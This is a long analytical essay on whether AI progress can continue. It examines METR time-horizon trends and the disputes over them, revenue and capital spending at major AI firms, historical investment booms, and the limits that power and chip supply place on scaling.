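The comparison that puts the single sigmoid clearly ahead is unfair to the exponential. Ge and colleagues score the curves by squared error in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by a quarter adds more than 60 times as much error as predicting double GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. METR fits the logarithms of these times, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The single sigmoid was also the only curve in the table that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error they used to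 score it.

The product of two exponentials in the bottom row has more than eight times the error of METR's single exponential, even though it can imitate that curve by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero. Much of the table therefore reflects what each curve was fitted to more than the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They offer the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast.

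Newer models provide a better test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A sigmoid that passes between those estimates at an inflection point in June must level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model isn't among the 15. The interval for that estimate began at 110 minutes, so it didn't rule out a 200-minute ceiling.

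Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the 200-minute ceiling. Its horizon, estimated at 14.5 or 12 hours, is about four times as long, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours (318 minutes), is well above the ceiling. The revised tasks tend to give recent models longer horizons, which could make this comparison too harsh. But raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase METR found for any model, would bring it to about 310 minutes, slightly below the bottom of the interval.

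The two-part model is harder to refute, because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. In the model, reasoning reaches half its maximum in June 2026, when growth in base abilities has already peaked, so horizons should roughly double from there and then stop growing. METR's original trend would have put them at four or five hours by the summer of 2026, which implies a ceiling of around ten hours, or about a quarter of a work week.

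None of this refutes the theorem, because it depends on the number of technologies still to come, which nobody knows. The theorem predicts that doubling times lengthen as each component matures, but METR's doubling times have shortened. A new component that started from nothing, as reasoning did in 2024, could explain a temporary shortening.

METR had rejected sigmoids on different grounds, because early data reveal so little about the ceiling. Similarly, the forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable models fit the January 2026 data equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. A good fit to past horizons is therefore also poor evidence for an exponential forecast.

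### Disputes over the measurements

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks in METR's test. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

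Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The corrections matter most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and move some of those horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the corrections don't seem to explain away the rapid growth as models crossed the easy stretch. When they estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solved, the rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its conversion into human time is wrong.

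Their finding complicates the November update. They see no particular reason why tasks longer than those in the old test should follow the same straight line. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, 20 and 60 hours, horizons will shoot up without much improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall.

The human times are another source of error. METR treats them as exact, although they often come from a few people or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from late November, included the uncertainty in these times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between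 two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which nobody outside METR can check. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished faster than typical professionals. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR's figure.

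Estimates of horizons at higher reliability are less certain. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon separately from the 50% one. An AI's 80% horizon can even fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. This matters for predicting when AI will be dependable, but has little bearing on whether the 50% trend has slowed.

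### Is the faster pace a one-off?

Even if the speed-up is real, it may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning (RL) and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

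If a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year while the share used for RL rises from 1% to 50% over two years, total compute grows 16-fold and the RL share grows 50-fold. RL compute therefore grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so RL compute has to grow at nearly the same fourfold annual rate as total compute. If RL was driving the growth in horizons, horizons should then grow more slowly, even though the developer is spending more than ever.

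Ord's analysis of RL costs uses the same logic, as does Ge and colleagues' reasoning component. The forum post is much more optimistic than either, because it predicts the slowdown but still holds that the current rate suggests a median of three years until AGI.

There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the post. xAI had apparently made most of the shift by Grok 4 in July 2025, but other developers may have started later, and the post's deadline is the end of 2027, so the prediction is still open. Better RL methods could also keep up the pace after the shift ends, as could AI's own contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that contribution. Decrypt reported the same month, however, that Google DeepMind's internal capability index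 had risen only at a steady rate.

### Work that needs judgement

RL works best on *verifiable tasks*, whose results a program can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests. RL is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Nearly all the tasks behind METR's trend are verifiable, so the trend could be measuring progress on the kind of task where AI improves fastest.

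METR's November update included tasks without a clear-cut answer, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised by the results.

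These results show how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving. METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to tell whether progress on judgement is slow. An AI could also improve a lot and still score zero, for example by going from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons measured on OpenAI's and Google's own work with the METR horizons that the same models' capability-index scores would predict. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest, so the gap was widening.

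That is the best evidence so far for slower progress on everyday work, but it covers only a few months, and Naam's comparison uses predicted METR horizons, which are less convincing than measured ones. The gap is not very surprising, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks and has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

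Scores on the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, have risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same results, GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, even though it can finish week-long software tasks.

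The two scores come from different organisations, which may have set up their agents differently, but a 16-fold rise in 13 months is far too large for that to explain. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only where a program can check the answer. But the score can't keep rising at this rate, because it is capped at 100% and can double only once more from 41.3%.

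## Can the spending keep growing?

AI progressed rapidly up to November 2026, and spending on chips and data centres rose just as rapidly. A few very large companies pay for most of it, and by the third quarter of 2026 most of them were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Spending can keep growing only if AI brings in much more revenue or outside investors keep covering the shortfall.

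### The size of the build-out

*Capital spending* is money spent on things that last, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to about $740 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion.

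Other counts of the four companies' total are similar. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put it at $745 billion in July. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts it above $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Some of this spending is not for AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run data centres for older services such as email, video and ordinary cloud computing.

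Spending in 2026 is about 1.8 times what it was in 2025. At that rate, the four companies would spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028, $4.3 trillion in 2029 and nearly $8 trillion in 2030. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and might be $150 trillion by 2030, so their spending would be about 5% of it. Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of world output, so the four companies' AI spending would make up around a fifth of all investment.

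This seems implausible unless AI had already transformed the economy, even if power grids and builders could keep up. Some forecasters already expect slower growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites forecasts from Evercore and Bank of America that AI capital spending will reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would be only about 1.35 times the four companies' 2026 total.

Slower growth in total spending would eventually limit individual training runs too. Developers can keep raising the cost of a run 2.8-fold a year for a while by giving each run a larger share of their chips, but that share can't exceed 100%.

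### What the spending has to earn

To be a sound investment, the equipment must earn back its cost, plus a return, before it wears out or becomes obsolete. If a company spends *P*, wants a yearly return of *r* and expects the equipment to last *n* years, it needs a yearly income of

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

after paying running costs such as electricity and staff. At a 10% return, recovering $740 billion takes about $195 billion a year over five years, or about $298 billion a year over three. The lifetime matters more than the return. Raising the return to 15% over five years only brings the figure to $221 billion.

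How long AI chips will stay useful is uncertain, because a working chip can become uneconomic once newer ones do the same job for much less. Buildings last longer but account for less of the cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost. The table shows how the required income changes if the other 20% lasts 20 years, and if older chips earn less as newer ones arrive.

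| Assumption (10% return on $740 billion) | Income needed each year, after running costs |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $195 billion |
| Everything lasts three years | $298 billion |
| Chips last five years, buildings 20 | $174 billion |
| Chips last three years, buildings 20 | $255 billion |
| Everything lasts five years, but earns a third less each year | $349 billion in the first year, $69 billion in the fifth |

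The last row follows from the DeepMind estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. If rents for computing power fall at the same pace, a chip's income drops by a third each year, so most of it has to come in early. A chip shortage would keep rents higher for longer.

These figures cover only what the four companies buy in 2026. If they kept spending $740 billion every year and the equipment lasted five years, they would eventually be recovering the cost of five years' purchases at once, which would take about $976 billion a year. That is an enormous sum for a software industry to earn, but it equals only about 1.6% of what the world pays its workers (roughly $60 trillion, or more than half of world output). Whether the spending makes economic sense therefore depends heavily on how much human work AI can do, which is also the subject of the debate about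 AGI.

Company profits don't yet reflect most of the cost. A company pays for a chip upfront but subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, as *depreciation*, over the chip's expected life. Spending of $740 billion reduces profits by $148 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, or by $247 billion a year over three. Lair (2026), in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*, argues that the full financial impact has not yet appeared on any company's income statement.

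### What AI earns now

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest test of whether AI can pay for itself, because they sell little else. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that both companies had their highest revenue yet in the third quarter of 2026, but only Anthropic was close to covering its costs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
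| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted operating margin is profit, calculated without certain costs, as a percentage of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, for example, leaves out $2.6 billion that it paid its staff in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

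OpenAI's loss grew between the second and third quarters, but its revenue rose by almost 50% while its costs rose by about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even in about a year. But revenue growth seems to have stopped since then. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in *annualised revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) gives roughly the same figure for the end of November. At that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. If costs kept growing at their earlier rate, revenue would only keep pace with them.

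A month before OpenAI gave the $50 billion figure, it had given investors a figure of $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, says the gap fuels talk of a bubble. Axios attributed the gap to accounting, reporting that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic's finances are public because it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. It reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money using notes that investors could convert into shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business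 generated $3.9 billion in cash.

Anthropic's finances had looked much weaker in 2025. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts that year's operating loss at more than $8 billion. Its finances improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of computing power. Tully calculates that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. That is strong evidence against the view that AI companies lose money on everything they sell. But Anthropic expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue.

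Together, the two companies earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion a year. Even if they had no costs, that would not cover the $195 billion a year needed to recover a single year of the big companies' spending. This comparison leaves out the money AI earns elsewhere. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and Meta says that AI improves its advertising, which makes up nearly all of its revenue. The cloud companies' sales of computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic should not be added, because those sales are part of what the two developers spend, and customers outside this group of companies must eventually pay for the build-out.

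### Where the rest of the money comes from

*Free cash flow* is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and positive at Microsoft. Even Microsoft has little room to spend more, since it generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its latest financial year and plans about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026.

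The companies raised their spending so fast partly by redirecting cash they used to save or pay out to shareholders, which they can do only once. When capital spending takes all the cash a business generates, it can grow no faster than that cash does unless the company borrows or sells shares. For example, if the cash grows by 20% a year, it can't fund spending that grows by 80%.

Borrowing has become more expensive. In *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Ortutay (2026) attributes this partly to fears of inflation and partly to the AI industry's demand for cash. Lenders worry that AI companies have taken on too much debt without a clear way to become profitable. Several technology companies have recently abandoned plans to list on the stock market. On one day in late October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because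 of worries about AI spending.

Investors were still willing to pay for a company they believed in. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The price was above the range Anthropic had first set, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day. In October, though, Tully had reported that the listing was expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and raise about $100 billion.

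Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of these orders, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, have nothing to do with data centres. The commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but the total doesn't imply a particular growth rate, because a 30-year lease adds little to any one year's spending.

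Anthropic's commitments are larger relative to its size. It has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The next year's spending alone slightly exceeds its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic can afford that year, since Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before its listing, and the listing added about $79 billion, not counting proceeds to existing shareholders. The remaining $830 billion depends on revenue it doesn't yet have. Anthropic also can't easily back out, because 70% of its main computing contracts by value, or $441 billion out of $630 billion, were non-cancellable when it filed to list.

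Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to rent them. 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the big technology companies' July results, points out that their bet depends partly on whether the two developers can keep raising money to honour those contracts. If investors stopped funding the developers, the cloud companies would lose customers for data centres they had already paid for, and would probably build fewer new ones.

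### The critics' case

In *AI Is Slowing Down*, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron (2026) argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He counts 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and cites Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but these inputs give $15 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders issue barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year and would have to issue $500 billion to $1 trillion. He also treats Alphabet's $85 billion share sale as a sign that debt is getting harder to find.

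The gap in lending is the strongest part of this argument, and the later rise in borrowing costs supports it. The figure of $15 trillion or more is less persuasive, because developers never finish every data centre they plan. Building a third of the planned 190 gigawatts would take a third of the money. Growth would then be slower than the plans imply, but this would still be by far the largest build-out of computing power in history.

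His $3 trillion target is also less absurd than it sounds. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue doubled each year from $108 billion, their total revenue from 2027 through 2030 would be about $3.2 trillion. Both were growing much faster than that in the third quarter. If their combined revenue grew 50% a year instead, the total would be only about $1.3 trillion.

Zitron's figures for Anthropic show how quickly the revenue a company needs can change. In June he counted $375 billion in computing commitments and wrote that Anthropic would need its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. Anthropic could reach that by growing 37% a year from its third-quarter revenue rate, and it grew more than that in the third quarter alone. But by November its commitments had risen to $900 billion. If a company signs new contracts as fast as its revenue grows, it remains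 just as exposed even if it beats every revenue forecast.

A more academic version of the criticism came in November 2026 from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." It found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms. The panel considers computing power for leading models too expensive, and expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

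The panel is right that AI has not yet earned back what companies have spent on it. Its point about macroeconomic data is weaker evidence of failure, because $108 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output, far too little to stand out in such data. It is more worrying for the companies that build AI that their customers are not seeing returns. A business may pay for AI as an experiment for a year or two, but it will eventually want a gain.

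### Growing revenue, falling prices and unmet demand

Defenders of the spending mostly point to how fast revenue is growing. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year, while capital spending grows 1.8-fold. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending, it will eventually catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and to strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, found in July that the cloud companies were also starting to show returns on their AI investments, though some of that income comes from AI developers who are spending investors' money.

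Falling prices help customers more clearly than they help investors. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, many uses that are too expensive today would soon become worthwhile, and the number of paying customers could grow enormously. OpenAI's strong third quarter followed aggressive price cuts. But if prices fall fivefold, revenue rises only if customers use more than five times as much AI. Developers can avoid this only if customers keep paying extra for the newest models. That requires the newest models to keep getting noticeably better, so a slowdown in capability would also hurt revenue.

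There is also good evidence that customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all reported faster growth in cloud revenue in July, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Meta had received many offers to rent its computing power. Empty data centres, a symptom of overbuilding in some earlier booms, are not the problem here. However, some of the would-be tenants are AI developers that depend on investors for money, and they would want less computing power if that funding shrank. Customers might also want much less than they do now if the price were high enough to earn the owners of the computing power 10% a year.

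These replies make a good case that spending can keep growing for another year or two, but none that 1.8-fold growth can last through 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* expects funding to fall behind before then.

### If the boom ends

Investors can lose money on AI, spending can stop growing, and AI progress can end, and each of these can happen without the others. People who argue about an AI bubble often treat them as a single event.

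Investors can lose money on a company that is still growing fast if the price they paid assumed even faster growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with the direct costs of providing the service no higher than 50% to 60% of revenue. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, the $1.5 trillion listing would require about $540 billion to $700 billion. Anthropic's revenue could reach $300 billion in 2030, more than four times its present rate, and still disappoint investors who bought shares in November.

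Losses like that could still reduce spending, because they make it harder to raise money. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic, who warns that the companies' growing debts could also raise borrowing costs for other businesses, and that a downturn among those companies could spread through the whole economy.

If spending stopped growing, total computing power would still rise. Suppose the four companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, with the same share going to chips as before, that chips lasted five years, and that performance per dollar improved 1.5 times. Because spending was much lower before 2026 and older chips are less powerful, the companies' total computing power would nearly double in 2027. Even if they halved their spending, their computing power would grow by almost half. Progress could then slow without stopping, particularly if better algorithms kept reducing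 the compute that each advance requires.

Earlier investment booms ended this way. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national output in 1847, while the $740 billion is a little over 2% of US output. (The AI100 panel's claim that AI investment has surpassed earlier booms is therefore true in dollars but not as a share of output.) Railway shares lost around two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. The network still more than doubled in those five years.

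After the crash of 1873, dozens of US railway companies went bankrupt and investors lost heavily. Spending collapsed, and builders laid only about a quarter as much new track in 1875 as in 1872. The network still grew from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to more than 160,000 in 1890.

The dot-com crash destroyed even more wealth. The Nasdaq index fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002, and telecommunications companies including WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt after laying far more optical fibre than anyone needed. But internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year. Buyers of the failed companies' cables paid a fraction of the cost of laying them, so they could sell capacity cheaply and still profit.

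The same could happen to data centres. A buyer who paid a fifth of the original price for $740 billion of equipment would need to earn about $39 billion a year, instead of $195 billion, to recover the money over five years. Developers that survived the crash could then rent computing power for much less than they pay now. They would also keep their trained models, which cost almost nothing to copy, and what they had learned about building better ones.

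AI chips, though, become obsolete much sooner than railways and fibre, which stay useful for decades. On the assumptions above, the four companies' 2026 purchases make up nearly two-thirds of their computing power at the end of that year. If they then bought nothing, most of that computing power would remain in use until about 2030, and nearly all of it would be gone a year later. AI developers could therefore still have plenty of computing power after a crash of two or three years, but a longer one would leave them with less than they had before.

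## Can chips, power and data keep up?

Chip production, electricity supply, the time needed to build data centres, and the amount of training data all limit AI scaling, however much money a company has. At the end of 2026, grid connections and chip supply are the tightest of these limits. They have delayed individual projects, but the world's AI computing power has still grown about 2.5-fold a year.

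### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be possible, and that power was likely to limit training first, followed by chips.

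| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations | When fourfold growth would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027 to 2030 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029 to 2032 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028 to 2034 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2031 to 2034 |

The dates in the last column are rough estimates projected from Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Because Epoch AI's limits describe supplies in 2030, dates before 2030 are probably somewhat too late and dates after 2030 somewhat too early.

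The latency limit exists because each adjustment to a model has to finish before the next one starts, and larger models need more adjustments. Developers can process more text in each adjustment, but beyond a certain amount this helps less and less, so at some point adding chips no longer makes a training run finish much sooner.

So far the forecast has held up well. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 25 times as much compute, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI later estimated average growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. Growth since Grok 4 is less clear, because developers rarely publish these figures and Grok 4 remained the largest known training run well into 2026.

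### Power

Epoch AI based the power estimate for its 2030 run on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on chips needing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW).

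One site could supply that much before 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, had a capacity of about 1.1 GW in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 6 GW in 2028.

The wider electricity system is growing much more slowly. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use about 1,000 TWh by 2030, Kitson reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By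 2030* (2026). Their share works out at an extra 44 GW of continuous demand.

Continuing the recent growth in AI computing power would require more than that. Chips have become about 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power roughly doubles the power needed each year. Epoch AI put AI's worldwide power use in the tens of gigawatts in July 2026. If it was 20 GW, two more doublings would add 60 GW by 2028. The IEA's projection therefore implies that growth in AI computing power will slow well before 2030, unless chips' energy efficiency improves much faster. But the projection assumes that governments keep their current policies, and a determined effort could exceed it.

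The world has enough electricity, since 1,000 TWh is only around 3% of what it uses. The difficulty is getting power to particular places. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, and the IEA expects that developers won't build all of them. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, and calls grids, rather than chips, the bottleneck.

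Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a company could arrange a large supply from gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to. Developers have a strong incentive to pay for this because idle chips lose value quickly. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, mostly for chips. If chips lose a third of their value each year, leaving them idle for a year without a grid connection would waste around $9 billion. A gas plant large enough to power the site costs perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion. Developers can also draw on several grids at once by spreading one training run across several sites.

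But turbines and transformers are also scarce, so paying more for them partly takes them from other buyers. Even so, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports rapid growth while these bottlenecks were tightening.

### Chips

An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. Manufacturers join the two in a difficult step called *advanced packaging*. In 2024, Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were limiting chip production. The IEA still listed shortages of both in November 2026.

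Even so, chip output has grown quickly. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, all in the chips it makes with Google. That is at least as much computing power as all the H100s made in 2024.

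The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 790 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 22 million. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips could do that with a third of its share. A tenth is realistic, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But to sustain that growth, chipmakers would have to sell nearly 40 times as much computing power in 2029 as they did in 2025.

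### Has hardware stopped improving?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that better chips will soon stop contributing to AI progress. Before a chip can calculate, it has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but moving data still takes a lot of energy because the amount rises steeply with distance. Figures in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) imply that fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Dettmers says designers could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits onto a chip, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use them.

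He thinks that performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that the gains since then have come from changes designers can make only once. They added faster memory and circuits specialised for AI arithmetic, and cut the number of bits used to store each number from 32 to 16, then 8, then 4. He expects any further change of this kind to improve one thing but worsen another. He also expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concluded in December 2025 that scaling had one or two years left.

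Dettmers claims more in his title than the hardware argument could prove. He defines AGI to include physical work, and part of his case is that robots will have limited uses.

Prices since 2018 don't fit his account well. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of an installed H100 at about $45,000. Its successor, about two years later, cost about $55,000 and did 2.5 times as many operations per second, so the cost per operation fell by about half. Both speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, so none of that drop came from using fewer bits. The speed at which the chip can read its memory rose about 2.4-fold, nearly as much as its computing speed.

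Another reply is that developers waste most of their chips' performance. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises an argument by Dan Fu, one of the company's executives, that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Using all of that capacity in training would multiply useful compute by five. But this too is a one-time gain, equal to less than two years of recent growth.

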